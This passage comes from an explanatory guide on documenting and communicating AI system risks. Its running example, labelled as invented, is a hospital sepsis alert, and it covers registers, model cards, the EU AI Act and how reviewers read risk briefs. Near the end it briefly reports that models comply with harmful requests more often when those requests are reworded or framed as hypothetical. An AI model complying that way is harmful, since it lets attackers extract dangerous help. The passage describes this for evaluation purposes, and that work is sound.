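Risk registers come from project management and have no single inventor. A register has one entry per risk, and the team updates it as ratings and safeguards change. It is usually part of a larger risk management file. The draft standard from CEN-CENELEC defines this file as the set of records and other documents that risk management produces, a definition it takes from the medical device standard. The test plan belongs in this file. The draft defines a record as a document that states results or provides evidence of activities, so a test report is a record, but a manager's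 assurance that "the check works" would not be.

Safety cases became common in Britain's nuclear and offshore oil industries. Engineers writing one state a claim, such as "the alert is acceptably safe for adults on general wards", divide it into smaller claims, and support each with evidence. They often draw the result as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation. For the invented hospital, one branch might claim that someone always notices a failed laboratory feed within two days, supported by a test report. A reviewer can then challenge that claim without rejecting the whole argument.

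*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies and describes two safety cases. Borg and colleagues wrote one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. SMIRK includes a monitor that recognises unfamiliar inputs, so the car can avoid acting on an unreliable prediction. Jia and colleagues add explanations of a clinical model's predictions to its safety case, and experts check whether the relationships behind the predictions make medical sense. In the sepsis alert, such a check might show how much the model relies on creatinine, which would support R3.

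| Document | What a reviewer of the alert can learn from it | What it leaves unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Whether the training data included enough dialysis patients | How well a model trained on the data works |
| Model card | What share of sepsis cases the model catches, overall and by group | Whether nurses act on the alerts |
| FactSheet or system card | How results travel from the laboratory to the pager | Whether the system suits these particular wards |
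| Use card | Who uses the alert, on whom and for what | How likely each harm is |
| Impact assessment | Who could benefit or suffer, and how | Whether the safeguards still work today |
| Risk register | Which risks the team knows about, how large they are and who owns them | Which risks nobody has found |
| Risk management file | What the team did and what its tests showed | Whether all this makes the alert safe enough |
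| Safety case | Why the team believes the alert is safe enough | What someone arguing the opposite would have found |

### A register entry for R1

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | R1: a laboratory data feed that fails unnoticed |
| Cause | An expired password stops the feed, or a restart resends an old file |
| Effect | The model scores patients on missing or old results, staff take the silence as reassuring, and treatment starts late, which can lead to organ failure or death |
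| Other systems affected | The kidney-injury warning, which uses the same feed |
| Rating before new safeguards | One failure in two years (range: one in 80 years to nearly three a year); 24 extra untreated cases per failure, or 12 a year; fails the limit of 15 per event |
| Safeguards | An alarm at the IT desk after fifteen minutes without results; a check on the age of results, which shortens an unnoticed failure from three weeks to two days |
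| Rating now | About two extra cases per failure, or one a year; meets all limits |
| Owner | The head of clinical IT, by name |
| Evidence | Two years of feed logs; report of a test on 12 November 2026, in which a technician stopped the feed and then resent a day-old file |
| Open action | Make both checks notify the wards as well as the IT desk, by 31 January 2027 |
| Trigger for review | Any feed failure; a change to the laboratory's software, units or passwords; a new system that uses the feed |
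| Date | Last reviewed 1 December 2026; next review by 1 June 2027 |

The entry gives quantities instead of "medium", so a reviewer can test the conclusion. The failure rate is very uncertain, but even at nearly three failures a year, R1 would cause six or seven extra cases, well under the board's limit of 20. The two-day figure matters far more. A failure that went unnoticed for two weeks would cause about 16 extra cases and exceed the limit of 15 per event, so a reviewer with ten minutes for R1 should spend them on the test report.

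The owner is someone who can order a repair. The deputy medical director is still responsible for the whole alert but could do little about a laboratory password. The triggers are needed because a feed that was safe in November may not be safe after the laboratory replaces its software in March, and the next scheduled review would come too late.

### Technical documentation under the EU AI Act

The formats above are voluntary unless a contract or an organisation's own rules require them. Providers of high-risk AI systems will have no such choice. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 11*, a provider must draw up technical documentation before it sells the system or puts it into service, and must keep it up to date. The documentation has to demonstrate compliance and contain at least the nine points in the European Commission's *Annex IV*:

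1. A general description, including the intended purpose, the version, the hardware and the instructions for use.
2. How the provider built the system: design choices and assumptions, training data, human oversight, planned changes, testing and cybersecurity.
3. How the system performs and how people control it, including its accuracy for specific groups, foreseeable unintended outcomes and sources of risk.
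4. Why the performance measures suit this system.
5. The risk management system.
6. Changes the provider makes over the system's life.
7. The harmonised standards the provider applied, or the solutions it used instead.
8. A copy of the EU declaration of conformity.
9. The arrangements for evaluating performance after release, including the monitoring plan.

Much of this overlaps with the voluntary formats, and the second point requires datasheets where relevant, but the provider can leave out less. A developer who writes a model card can skip the results for separate groups, whereas a company selling the sepsis alert for use on dialysis patients would have to report its accuracy for them. The person responsible must also date and sign every test report, which makes it harder to produce the evidence after the fact.

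These documents also have different readers. Anyone can read a public model card, while technical documentation is for authorities and the outside bodies that assess products. CEN-CENELEC's draft also distinguishes technical documentation from documentation for users, such as manuals. A hospital that buys an alert will therefore receive instructions for use, but may have to negotiate access to the test reports. It would do well to write that access into the contract, because it has less bargaining power after the purchase.

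Small firms, and the somewhat larger ones the Act calls small mid-caps, may supply the nine points on a simplified form, which the assessment bodies must accept. The high-risk duties start in December 2027 at the earliest, so there is no collection of finished files to audit yet, and the evidence on how people fill in such documents comes from voluntary ones.

### How complete the documents are

The best-known audit of model cards is now mainly of historical interest because Hugging Face, the site it covered, has grown so much since. In 2024, Weixin Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 model cards there and found that developers tended to describe training but neglect evaluation and environmental impact. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face Models*, found 2.9 million public models on the site, 1.1 million of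 them added in 2025.

Erfan and colleagues ran a tool on the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The tool converts each model's page into an AI bill of materials, a machine-readable list of what the model consists of and where it came from.

| Information | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Name and version | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Datasets | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Link to a research paper | 14% |
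| Safety-risk assessment | 10% |
| A description with real content | 0.2% |
| Energy consumption | 0.02% |

Almost every model had some text in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder. The average completeness score of 54 out of 100 therefore overstates how complete the documentation is. It includes 20 points for details such as the file's format and serial number, which every file has.

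Some of the gaps may come from the tool, which found no statement of intended use and no performance measure for any of the 97,940 models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports performance measures in more than 90 of 100 Hugging Face cards, so the tool probably fails to extract these fields. The zeros are therefore weak evidence of what developers write.

Manual checks also give mixed results. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected cards by hand and found no information about evaluation in about 74% of them and none about training in 80%. The choice of models may explain much of the difference between the two studies, so it would be unwise to quote a single percentage for the whole site. A full card makes a model easier to judge but isn't a sign of quality, since the 2025 paper also found that some models with thorough cards performed poorly.

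Large companies also leave gaps in what they disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators of disclosure. The average score was about 41, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people use their models and the effects of that use. They often published evaluations of capabilities and risks, but with too little detail for outsiders to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how far its test questions overlapped with its training data, which can inflate test scores.

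The fall from 58 to 41 partly reflects changes in the index. Wan and colleagues revised the indicators and added companies, and for six companies they had to collect the information themselves instead of relying on a company report. Some companies also disclosed less. AI21 Labs, one of the top three, published its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

### Why fields stay empty

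Fields that software can fill in, such as name and version, are nearly always complete, but those that require a person to investigate or make a judgement are often empty, sometimes because the evidence doesn't exist. For example, a developer who never measured performance on dialysis patients can't report it. Nirujan and colleagues describe a study of 85 open-source projects that used software libraries for fairness, privacy or explanation. The projects' developers mostly logged training results and system performance, and rarely logged fairness measures or results for subgroups.

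Another problem is deciding who should fill in the template. The data engineer knows where the laboratory results came from, the modeller knows the test scores and the nurse knows what happens on the ward, but usually only one of them receives the template. Nirujan and colleagues report that documentation suffers when the work is spread across people with different technical knowledge, and that organisations often give nobody a clear incentive to do it. A developer who uploads a model for anyone to use also can't know that a hospital will run it on inpatients, so they can honestly write only a little under "risks in use".

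Outside scrutiny may encourage developers to document limitations. In Erfan and colleagues' data, 49% of the models with both a research paper and a named dataset had a statement of limitations, compared with 7% of those with neither. Academic reviewers expect authors to discuss limitations, so the text may already exist when the developer writes the model card. However, teams that publish papers may be more careful in general.

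### Late, outdated and generic documents

Suppose a hospital switches on a machine-learning alert in March, and a manager writes the impact assessment in April because an auditor asked for it. By then the hospital has set the alert's threshold and trained the staff, so the manager has little reason to look for harms that would require a different design, and the section on alternatives will be brief.

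In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the fire, had missed the key dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for some 30 years. Reviewers can look for the same problem by comparing the dates of the tests, the document and the decision, and they should treat a document written after the decision as a defence of it.

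Documents written on time can still go out of date as the data, code and settings change, a problem Nirujan and colleagues call code–document drift. When the invented hospital lowers the alert's threshold for dialysis patients, the model card in the committee's folder still shows 40% sensitivity for that group and the old number of false alarms. A reviewer who relied on it would overestimate R3 and underestimate R2, since the new threshold produces more false alarms on the kidney ward. Extra copies make this worse, because someone may correct the one on the IT department's site and forget the one in the folder.

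CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on logging, defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. This definition offers a way to decide which changes need the most attention. Under the draft, logs should also be detailed enough for an authority to reconstruct how the system was working and compare it with the approved version. A reviewer can use such logs to check whether a document matches the system that actually ran.

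Generic text is hard to object to because it is usually true. For example, "The model may perform less well for some populations" applies to almost every model. A specific statement would give the measured difference: "The alert caught 48 of 120 dialysis patients with sepsis, compared with 792 of 1,080 others." A reviewer can check whether a sentence is generic by replacing the system's name with another. If the sentence would still be true, it provides no information about this system in particular.

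Many model cards would fail this test, since nearly all the risk sections that Rao and colleagues collected were copies. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) describes an analysis of 256 cards in which the most common ethical themes were risks in the model's behaviour, intended uses and ways to reduce the risks. These are the right subjects, but a developer can cover them all in sentences that would apply to any model.

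### Text drafted by language models

A language model can fill every empty field in a model card, which makes poor documents harder to recognise. Erfan and colleagues could identify placeholders by their appearance, but they would probably have counted a fluent paragraph about limitations as real content, even if nobody had tested anything. As more developers draft model cards this way, counts of completed fields will become a weaker measure of how well they document their models.

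If the hospital in the invented example asked a language model to write the alert's model card from the alert's code, the card would leave out dialysis because the code doesn't mention it. The language model would probably write a sensible sentence about performance varying between patient groups. An empty field would be more useful to reviewers, because someone might ask why it was empty.

The hospital can still save time by having a language model draft the wording. Software should copy every figure from the test results, the model should leave a field blank when it has no source, and a named person should sign the result. The system in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* follows a similar rule for its references.

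A second language model may not be a reliable safeguard. Nirujan and colleagues cite work in which a model's verdicts changed when researchers changed the order of equivalent prompts and examples. They also warn that a supplier can update such a model without notice, so the same check may give different results from one month to the next. An organisation that uses a second model should record its version and retest it regularly.

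### Documents generated from the pipeline

A better way to keep documents current is to write them while building the model. Bhat and colleagues built a tool called DocML for JupyterLab, a program in which many data scientists write code. DocML prompts developers to document their work as they go and links each passage to the code it describes. Recording a decision when it is made takes less effort than reconstructing it months later, and the links show developers which text to revise when they change the code.

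Other groups automate more of the documentation. Their pipelines (the software that prepares data and trains, tests and releases a model) write each test result into the document and store the two under the same version number. Kalokyri and colleagues' AI Model Passport links a health project's records of data preparation, training and approvals in a form that auditors and software can read.

Some systems also use hashes, short codes computed from the contents of a file. Any change to the file produces a different code. If the invented hospital put the approved model's hash on the model's card, a program could compare it every night with the hash of the model on each server. This would reveal whether a withdrawn version was still running, which is a failure listed in the team's FMEA.

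Release gates address the problem of documents that come too late. Butt and colleagues propose a pipeline that releases a model only when the required evidence exists and meets the rules. Another design sets extra requirements for riskier systems, such as fairness tests and human approval. For railways and aviation, researchers have proposed linking the pipeline to certification, so that a change in operating conditions triggers an update of the safety evidence.

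A gate can only enforce the rules someone gives it. If the hospital required 70% sensitivity overall, the gate would release an alert that missed most dialysis patients, with complete and accurate documents. The gate would also miss R2, because no test in the pipeline measures how tired nurses are of false alarms. Strict gates may even encourage teams to produce whatever file the software checks for.

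There is little evidence that these tools work in practice. Nirujan and colleagues found many designs and prototypes but few evaluations in real production or over long periods. They also found that fewer studies offered concrete ways to assign human responsibility. Their selection of studies is uncertain because the two screeners often disagreed about which to include (their agreement on full texts was 0.28, where 1 is perfect).

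Adoption is also low. The review describes a study of 53,925 open-source projects in which developers used simple experiment-tracking tools far more than tools for checking models after release, and resisted anything that meant rebuilding their pipeline. It makes sense for the invented hospital to start with the nightly hash comparison and a rule that nobody changes the alert's threshold without updating its card and register, because neither requires a new pipeline.

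## Telling reviewers which risks matter most

Reviewers can have a complete, current set of documents and still miss the main problem. Suppose the risk management file for the invented hospital's sepsis alert runs to 140 pages, and the approval committee has twenty minutes for it. The alert's team has communicated a risk only when a committee member can close the file and state six things:

1. what may happen
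2. to whom
3. how likely it is
4. how sure the team is
5. what the team has done about it
6. what decision the committee has to make.

Before the vote, the team can ask one committee member to explain each risk in their own words, to find out whether they understood it. For R1 (the laboratory feed), a good answer would be that the feed could fail unnoticed for up to two days, and about two patients with sepsis would then lose their warning. It would add that this might happen once in two years, an estimate based on a single failure, and that the team has added two checks, tested them in November, and wants the committee to let the alert keep running. A member who remembers only a medium rating for "data quality" could not question any of this.

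### The Impact Assessment Card study

Bogucka and colleagues ran the most direct test of a short format against a long one. They asked 12 people in three focus groups what a summary of an AI system should contain, then designed a one-page card. The top of the card gives the system's purpose and its risk class under the EU's AI Act. The benefits come next, followed by each risk beside its safeguard, with marks showing whom the risk affects. The card also covers the data, the models and where to report a problem.

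The researchers then recruited 235 people: 65 AI developers, 65 compliance experts and 105 members of the public who matched the US population by age, sex and race. Each person read a card about one hypothetical system and a full report about another. Reports covered the same subjects as cards, but in more words. The systems were a supermarket checkout that identifies customers by their faces and a camera that reads licence plates in the supermarket's car park. After reading each document, participants wrote an email of 50 to 250 words for or against the system. The developers and compliance experts wrote to an ethics committee, and the public wrote to whoever had installed the system.

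| Card / report | Developers | Compliance experts | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email quality, out of 5 | 3.53 / 2.17 | 3.59 / 2.31 | 2.92 / 1.91 |
| Arguments per email | 3.53 / 2.61 | 3.26 / 2.95 | 2.34 / 1.57 |
| Time to read and write | 6 min 5 s / 7 min 40 s | 7 min 24 s / 9 min 55 s | 5 min 26 s / 6 min 34 s |
| Usability score, out of 100 | 67 / 59 | 69 / 58 | 63 / 49 |
| Preferred by | 58% / 42% | 58% / 42% | 70% / 30% |

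Across all groups, emails written with the card scored an average of 3.33, compared with 2.12 for those written with the report. Members of the public who had the card wrote better emails than compliance experts who had the report.

Two of the paper's authors rated the emails without knowing which document each writer had read, and they agreed on 85% of the ratings, so simple favouritism is unlikely. The scoring rules are a bigger concern. An email needed at least two risks and two safeguards to score 3, and more than two of each to score 4. The card pairs every risk with a safeguard in a short phrase, so its readers could meet these requirements by copying from it. Copying probably doesn't explain the whole gap in scores, because compliance experts made only slightly more arguments with the card but scored much higher.

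Writing a better email also doesn't mean making a better decision. Participants chose whether to support or oppose the systems, and emails on both sides scored almost the same. Neither system existed, so their choices had no real consequences. The study didn't test whether readers notice risks missing from the card, which matters more to a reviewer than how well they repeat the risks it lists.

Some participants raised this problem themselves. One developer found the card a little simple and worried that "there may be something missing in the big picture". Compliance experts complained that the card didn't fully explain some of its content. People who recommended rejecting a system were less likely to prefer the card than those who recommended adopting it, perhaps because an objection takes more detail to support. Bogucka and colleagues don't think cards should replace reports where someone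 has to prove compliance. A hospital could reasonably give its committee a single page, as long as every claim on it cites the evidence in the file.

### Words for probability

Institutions define "likely" differently, so a short summary that calls a risk only "likely" or "unlikely" can be misread. According to *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, "likely" means 66–90% to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 66–100% to the UN's climate panel, 60–90% to NATO and 55–80% in US intelligence reports. An outcome with a 58% chance is therefore "likely" by the US intelligence definition but not by the other three.

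Readers' interpretations of probability words vary far more when the words are not defined. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements from US intelligence reports, asked what range of probabilities the writers had in mind, and measured how far each answer overlapped with the official range.

| How readers could see the official range | Average overlap |
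|---|---|
| Not at all | 32% |
| Through a link to a table | 39% |
| By moving the mouse over the word | 40% |
| In brackets after the word | 66% |

Only 47% of the people who had a link to the definitions opened it. A hospital that defines "unlikely" in an appendix should expect similarly few reviewers to look it up, and would do better to write "unlikely (about one failure in two years)" each time.

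Even trained professionals disagree about what words like "likely" mean. Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, asked 19 professional forecasters in Scotland how many of 100 slopes would avalanche if "triggering is likely". Their answers ranged from 8 to 64, and ten forecasters answered 50 or less, although they all work for the same service and use the same words in public warnings. They may never have noticed the disagreement. The reviews cited in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* suggest that each person tends to use such words consistently, but that people differ from one another.

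The severity of an outcome can also affect the word people choose for its likelihood. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, weather forecasters in Southeast Asia tended to rate an event as more likely when they saw it as more severe. A hospital team could make the same mistake if it thinks about a patient's death before estimating how often the laboratory feed fails. The team should take the frequency from the logs first and then discuss severity.

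EFSA's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* notes that researchers who study these expressions agree in criticising their use without numbers. The numbers also have to be in a form readers can use.

### Percentages and counts

Suppose the hospital's team tells the committee that 5% of inpatients develop sepsis, and that the alert goes off for 70% of them and for 12% of everyone else. A member wants to know what share of the alerts are correct. Many people would answer 70%, but the calculation is:

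Share correct = (5% × 70%) / (5% × 70% + 95% × 12%) = about 23%

The same facts are easier to follow as counts. Of 2,000 patients, 100 develop sepsis, and the alert goes off for 70 of them. It also goes off for 230 of the other 1,900. That makes 300 alerts, of which 70 are correct. Psychologists call these counts natural frequencies because they are what someone would get by counting patients.

In *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* (Hoffrage, Hafenbrädl and Bouquet, 2015), 259 business students and 181 executives got 20% of the answers to problems of this kind right with percentages and 39% with counts. In *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks*, medical students improved from 7% to 45%. A diagram helps further. Participants in *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning* solved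 42% of problems with counts in a text and 60% with a tree that split the patients into groups, and they usually took less time with the tree.

Doctors on the committee may need this help as much as anyone. In *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning*, Hefter, Hinkel and Hinkel (2026) gave 30 physicians and 56 students eight medical problems stated in percentages. Between 65% and 93% of the participants got each problem wrong, often with confidence. Specialists and senior physicians did better than junior doctors but still got most of the problems wrong. The sample was small, and the physicians came from only two hospitals.

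Most people get the answer wrong even when they are given counts. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which 4% of people solved the problems with probabilities and 24% with counts. In the paper's own experiment, many participants turned the counts back into probabilities and then struggled with the calculation. The team should therefore give the committee the answer, such as "77 of every 100 alerts are false alarms", and put the counts underneath for anyone who wants to check it.

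### Scales and matrices

Risk matrices can rank risks wrongly, and people struggle to compare risks with them. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two online experiments with 2,699 people in total, recruited to match the UK population by age and sex. Each level of likelihood or impact was five times the one before, as on the likelihood scale of the UK's National Risk Register. People who read an ordinary matrix averaged 6.8 out of 8 on questions about looking up a single risk, but only 7.6 out of 18 on questions about comparing risks. People who read a short paragraph of text instead averaged 7.2 on the comparison questions, a difference small enough to be chance.

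In the second experiment, one group saw levels labelled 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and another saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each level was five times the last. The first group scored 7.6 on the comparison questions and the second scored 10.4. This simple change of labels helped more than any change to the shape of the matrix, though readers still got over 40% of the comparisons wrong. Each matrix showed only one or two risks, so a matrix may have a larger advantage over text when there are twenty.

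Ebert and colleagues found the same difficulty with the avalanche danger scale. Its five levels stand for a danger that rises more and more steeply, but about 90% of the 320 users who answered, and 80% of the forecasters, didn't read it that way. On average, users' estimates of the chance of setting off an avalanche rose in nearly equal steps across the five levels, at 9%, 24%, 46%, 66% and 84%. The survey accepted only whole percentages, which made it hard to give a very low figure for the first level. Even so, a committee that sees R1 at level 2 and R2 at level 4 may well conclude that R2 is twice as large, although the hospital's estimates before the new safeguards were 12 and 168 extra untreated cases a year.

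Asking reviewers which format they like is a poor way to choose one. In Sutherland's study, 42% of participants preferred the labels 1 to 5, while only 35% preferred the labels that helped them. In *Improving patient understanding of prenatal screening tests*, almost 30% of people interpreted the test results correctly from counts and almost nobody did from percentages, but people rated the two versions about equally useful. For the same reason, the preferences and usability scores in the card study are weaker evidence than the emails. A hospital comparing two versions of a summary should ask readers factual questions about each one.

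### Several scores for the same system

Summaries often combine many results into one rating, and the method of combining them can change how the systems rank. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) shows this for general-purpose AI models. Its dashboard covers four large-scale risks named in the EU's code of practice for such models: help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.

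The researchers took 1,188 test items from 19 public benchmarks. They reworded each item in several ways meant to keep the harm the same, and also placed it in a simulated workplace. They scored 18 models, with higher scores for safer behaviour. The dashboard's average view includes a model's scores on all these versions. The worst-case view takes the model's lowest score across the versions of each item, then averages those scores.

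| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

These two models tie on the average but are 13 points apart in the worst case. All 18 models score lower in the worst case than on average, by about 15 to 37 points. The worst case is more relevant to an attacker who can keep rewording a request until one version works, and the average is more relevant to ordinary use. But some of the lowest scores may come from faulty items, because a person who checked a sample of the new versions judged that 83% of them kept the original harm, and only 67% in the manipulation category. The lowest of several scores also tends to fall as testers add more versions, even if the model is no less safe.

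Users of the dashboard can also choose how much a model's capability should count against it:

Score = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the capability score and w is the weight, from 0 to 1. In an invented example, model A has s = 80 and c = 60, and model B has s = 70 and c = 30. At w = 0, A scores 80 and B scores 70. At w = 0.5, A scores 57 and B scores 70, so the order reverses although neither model has changed.

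A reader can judge such a rating only by tracing it to its evidence. On the dashboard, each rating opens into a list of the benchmarks it is based on, with a sentence on what each one measures and a link to its source. A reader can then see whether a rating rests on a few narrow tests, or disagree with the choice of benchmarks. Of the 21 users Emmerson and colleagues surveyed, 20 said they understood what the score represents and 15 said they could find its sources, but only 10 said they understood what it does *not* represent. The group was small and reported on its own understanding, so the true figures may be lower. The score's limits should appear next to it because users found them the hardest part to understand.

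The sepsis alert had several defensible scores before the new safeguards. It caught 70% of sepsis cases overall and 40% of those in dialysis patients, and staff acted on a correct alert in 63% of cases. A team that reports only one of these figures is choosing for the committee and should explain that choice.

### Uncertainty, dissent and gaps in testing

The team needs to report how likely a failure is separately from how sure it is of that estimate. For R1, the committee needs the estimated failure rate, the range around it and an explanation that the range is so wide because the team has seen only one failure. It also needs to know that the range doesn't affect the decision, because R1 now meets the board's limits even at the top of the range.

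Some professionals resist numbers because they look more scientific than the judgement behind them. Wintle and colleagues describe a Canadian intelligence unit whose analysts raised this objection when their director began putting numbers next to words such as "very unlikely". Over eight years the analysts got used to the numbers, and the director reported that they paid more attention to their own judgements. Giving a range with a short note on its source should address most worries about false precision.

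Averaging a team's estimates tends to hide disagreement. If one expert expects 5 extra untreated cases a year and another expects 40, a report of "about 22" gives an estimate that neither believes. It is more useful to name the people who disagree, give each one's reason, and state what evidence would settle the question.

The team should also list the groups, places and conditions it hasn't tested, starting with those where a failure would do the most harm. For example, a team that never tested an alert on pregnant patients could truthfully write "we found no problems in pregnant patients", but reviewers need to know about the missing test because it should affect their decision about using the alert in the maternity ward.

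### A one-page brief on the sepsis alert

The invented hospital has now added its three safeguards, and its board applies its limits to best estimates. The team's brief to the approval committee might look like this:

| Part | Invented text |
|---|---|
| Decision, 4 December 2026 | Should the alert keep running on the general wards until 30 June 2027? We expect it to cause 27 extra untreated cases a year. The board's limit is 25, so a yes also needs the board's agreement. The committee could instead restrict the alert or switch it off. We recommend a yes, with monthly figures to the committee. |
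| What the alert does | Each month about 100 of our 2,000 inpatients develop sepsis. The alert catches about 70 of them, and staff act on about 63 of those alerts. There are also more than 230 false alarms. An "extra untreated case" is a patient with sepsis who loses the benefit of the alert because of a risk below. Doctors may still treat some of them in time. |
| R2: staff stop acting on alerts | **17 extra cases a year** (range 0 to 50). After many false alarms, staff may ignore a correct alert. They acted on 88% of alerts in November, compared with 90% in the earlier audit. Below 87.6%, R2 breaks its limit of 20 cases. Ward managers now get monthly figures. Work to reduce false alarms should finish in June. |
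| R3: dialysis patients | **9 extra cases a year** (range 0 to 19). With the new threshold, the alert catches about 65% of sepsis cases in dialysis patients and 72% in others. The gap of 7 percentage points meets the limit of 10, but it could be as large as 16. We measured it on 120 past cases, not on new patients. |
| R1: laboratory feed fails unnoticed | **1 extra case a year** (range 0 to 7). Missing or old results make patients look healthier than they are. Two checks now find a failure within two days; we tested them on 12 November. They don't yet warn the wards. The head of clinical IT will fix this by 31 January. |
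| Disagreement | The senior nurse on the kidney ward opposes the new threshold. She expects the extra false alarms to make staff there ignore alerts. We will report that ward's response rate separately from January. |
| Not tested | Pregnant patients, so the alert stays off on the maternity ward. Response rates at night. How many of these patients doctors would treat in time without the alert. |
| Evidence | November response report; threshold test; register entries R1 to R3. Owner: the deputy medical director. |

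A poor version could cover the same alert in fewer words, and every sentence in it would be defensible:

> The sepsis alert uses advanced machine learning to support early treatment and catches 70% of cases. Staff engagement is strong, at 88%. Potential issues include data quality, user engagement and performance in some populations. All known risks have safeguards, and serious incidents are unlikely. The overall risk is medium. Further details are in the risk management file.

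| Poor version | What the committee loses |
|---|---|
| No request for a decision | Members may "note" the paper and move on, and the alert keeps running by default |
| "Catches 70% of cases" | The 30 missed patients a month, the lower figure for dialysis patients and the false alarms |
| "Staff engagement is strong, at 88%" | The fact that this is the largest risk, less than half a percentage point from breaking its limit |
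| "Data quality, user engagement and performance in some populations" | Who could be hurt and how. These are topics, in no order of importance |
| "Safeguards are in place" | What they are, who tested them and what is still missing, such as a warning to the wards |
| "Unlikely" | A number. One member may think of 5% and another of 30% |
| "Overall risk: medium" | The three separate risks, and a total that exceeds the board's limit |
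| No range, disagreement or gaps | Any reason to ask a question |
| "Further details are in the file" | Probably the details themselves, since many readers won't look |

The ranges in the better brief also help the committee decide where to focus. November's 88% comes from only about 300 alerts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 91%. At 84%, R2 would cause about 50 extra cases a year. The committee can't tell from one month whether R2 meets its limit, so it has good reason to ask for monthly figures and to spend most of its twenty minutes on this risk.

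### Omission, burying and favourable framing

A team can mislead its reviewers without writing anything false, by leaving out a serious risk, placing it where few people will read it, or wording it so that it seems smaller than it is. Any of these should count as a failure of the report, just as a wrong figure would. This can happen unintentionally, because people who have worked on a system for two years may sincerely regard its benefits as the main thing to report.

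Omissions are the hardest faults to spot from the brief alone. The simplest check is to compare it with the risk register and ask about every risk that appears only in the register. Some omissions do show in the brief itself. If it gives results for all patients together but none for separate groups, that suggests that nobody checked the groups or that somebody left out unfavorable results. A brief that lists no untested areas is also suspicious, because no hospital can test everything. So is a brief that reports no disagreement when the reviewer knows that the kidney ward objected.

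Burying a risk works only if readers don't read far enough to find it. In the study by Wintle and colleagues, even the people who opened the linked table did so for only about two of the eight statements. To check for burying, a reviewer can find the worst risk in the full file and see where it appears in the summary. Other signs are several paragraphs of benefits before the first risk, a list ordered alphabetically or by department instead of by size, and one serious risk among fifteen trivial ones. If R2 came twelfth, after a paragraph on the colour of the pager's warning light, the committee would probably run out of time before reaching it.

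Favourable framing influences people even when the numbers are the same. Wintle and colleagues cite an experiment in which almost three times as many people endorsed a treatment with "some possibility" of being effective as one whose effectiveness was "quite uncertain", although other people gave the two phrases the same probability. A reviewer can test for this by reversing a claim. For example, "the alert catches 70% of cases" becomes "the alert misses 30 of every 100 patients with sepsis". If the second version would change the discussion, the brief should contain both.

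The choice of comparison can also make a system look better than it is. The team could truthfully write that the alert's performance for dialysis patients has "risen from 40% to 65%", which suggests the problem is solved, and leave out that performance for other patients is still 72%. Reviewers should be wary when a brief gives benefits as numbers of patients but harms as percentages, or when its main measure differs from the one in the previous brief. If the November brief gave the share of alerts that staff acted on but the December brief gives only the total number of alerts, reviewers should first ask for December's share.

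## How reviewers question the evidence and decide

Even an honest brief is the team's own account of its work. At the invented hospital, the people who wrote the brief on the sepsis alert also built the alert, chose its tests and want it to stay on. Someone else has to check whether the brief is accurate before the approval committee votes.

### The steps of a review

A review starts with intake. A coordinator checks that the system's purpose, version and tier match the inventory and that the file contains the evidence the brief cites. The coordinator returns incomplete files at this point, because a committee that discovers a missing test during the meeting will be tempted to vote anyway. Once the file is complete, the coordinator chooses reviewers who did not work on the system.

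Independent testing comes next. The tester doesn't need to repeat everything, only the claims on which the decision depends. For the alert, these tests might take a week:

- Resend a day-old laboratory file without warning the IT desk, and time how long it takes someone to react.
- Recalculate November's response rate from the pager logs and patient records.
- Try the new dialysis threshold on patients whose data the team didn't use to set it.
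- Pick 50 correct alerts at random and count how many of those patients were already on antibiotics when the pager went off.

The last test would fill a gap acknowledged in the brief. If doctors had already started treatment in half the cases, the alert would help at most 32 patients a month instead of 63.

An outside test can show that a model performs much worse than its developer reported. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a commercial model on the records of about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan. The developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but the researchers measured 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases. It flagged a patient who had not received antibiotics in time in only 7% of the sepsis cases.

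Tests of language models also need to resemble real work. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* describes research in which reasoning models complied with harmful requests more often when the prompt presented the requests as hypothetical. A tester who uses obviously artificial cases may therefore measure behaviour that users will never see.

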